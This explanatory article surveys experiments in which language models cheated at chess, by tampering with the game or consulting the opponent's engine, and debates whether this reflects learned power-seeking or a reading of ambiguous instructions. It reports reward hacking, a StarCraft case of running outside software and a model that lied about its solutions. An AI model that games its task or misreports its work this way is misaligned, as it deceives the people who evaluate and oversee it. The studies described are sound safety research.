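In early 2025, the research organisation Palisade Research asked seven language models to beat Stockfish. TIME reports that none was nearly strong enough to win by playing chess. The models could access the computer environment running the game and reason in a scratchpad before each move. The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model.

OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat by tampering with the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers prompted them, and the newer o1 and o3-mini did not try.

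The rates are approximate, because developers can change a model without telling its users. In preliminary tests, o1-preview had cheated more often, and the researchers left those results out after the rate dropped. Heavy demand for R1 also kept them from giving it as much time to reason. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers think cheating at chess shows that making AI agents safe is still an unsolved problem, not that machines are about to take over.

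Omohundro had described a similar shortcut in 2008. If a chess robot's goal were to raise an internal count of its wins, it could increase the count without playing. Palisade's models, by contrast, received their goal as an instruction in ordinary language, so they also had to interpret what winning meant.

Later experiments used a related test by Goodhart Labs, which told the model that the test measured its own chess ability and that only a win would score. The model could find the opponent's engine on the computer and use it to choose moves, which the instructions did not explicitly forbid. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* (2026) reports Goodhart Labs' results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and repeats the test with different software. Hoang's *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026) follows the original setup more closely and then changes the wording.

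| Experiment | Instructions | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart Labs | Original | 18 of 20 |
| echohive | Original | 3 of 10 |
| echohive | Original, after an agreement to be honest | 0 of 10 |
| Hoang | Original | 20 of 20 |
| Hoang | With a definition of "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
| Hoang | "Own reasoning" in place of "ability" | 1 of 10 |

With the engine's help, Astra won 19 of Hoang's 20 original games and drew the other. When it relied on its own reasoning, it usually lost.

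The samples are small, especially echohive's. If the honesty agreement had no effect, all three cases of engine use would still fall among the ten games without it about 11% of the time. Hoang's effect is too large to be due to chance. Hoang tried 41 versions of the instructions and retested the five most promising in ten new games each, so selecting the luckiest versions cannot explain their low rates of engine use. One of the five, which defined ability as the model's own knowledge, still led to engine use in three games.

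Models have taken similar shortcuts in other games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly downloaded and ran a leading human-written program during a StarCraft tournament (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft*, 2026). The problem may be shrinking. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice's results partly agree. Across a set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it sometimes lied about its solutions.

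### A learned value or explicit reasoning

One explanation for the cheating is that reinforcement learning rewards success on many hard tasks, and so teaches a general tendency to take control of whatever decides the result. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that training models to solve difficult challenges trains them "to be relentless". The only two models that cheated without prompting, o1-preview and R1, were among the first language models trained this way on a large scale, which supports this explanation. But o1 and o3-mini, also reasoning models, did not cheat, so the training does not always have this effect. OpenAI may have added safeguards by then.

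The other explanation is that the models worked out the shortcut from their instructions. In one losing position, o1-preview noted that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then tampered with the game. Hoang's results favour this explanation. Changing "ability" to "own reasoning" in the instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour, whereas a general drive to control the outcome should have persisted. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, in which case it misread an ambiguous rule rather than knowingly breaking one.

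Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, objected that users have to know which wording is safe before they give an AI system a task. Hoang found the safe wording only after seeing the model use the engine. This practical objection is strong, but it doesn't show that the model values control for its own sake.

A better reply from supporters of the learned-value explanation is that a good compiled valuation should be sensitive to context. AlphaZero's evaluation of a queen sacrifice can reverse when a single pawn moves, but this doesn't show that it reasons about queens from first principles. A language model could likewise have learned to value outside help on tasks that look like problems to solve, and not on tasks that look like tests of its own thinking. The model's written reasoning doesn't rule this out. *o1 is a bad idea* points out that this kind of training rewards any text that leads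 to better answers, so the text need not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Supporters of the reasoning explanation can answer that a learned value cannot be tested as an explanation if it can be adjusted to fit every result. They can also point out that control of the game was useful in all these experiments, so the models had a reason to seek it without a learned attachment to resources. Researchers could test this by offering a model extra access or computing power that cannot affect its score. If the model took it anyway, particularly with no opportunity to reason first, a learned value would be the better explanation. If it took only useful resources, explicit reasoning would be enough to explain its behaviour.

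Models in the chess experiments could also gain unusually complete control. Tarsney's results suggest that the usefulness of power predicts behaviour best when an agent can get close to absolute power, and a model that can rewrite a game has nearly absolute power over the result. Outside such a test, gaining more control usually involves risks and sacrifices, and other people can take it back. A model that cheats when one step settles the game may behave quite differently when it would have to gather power slowly and make those sacrifices.
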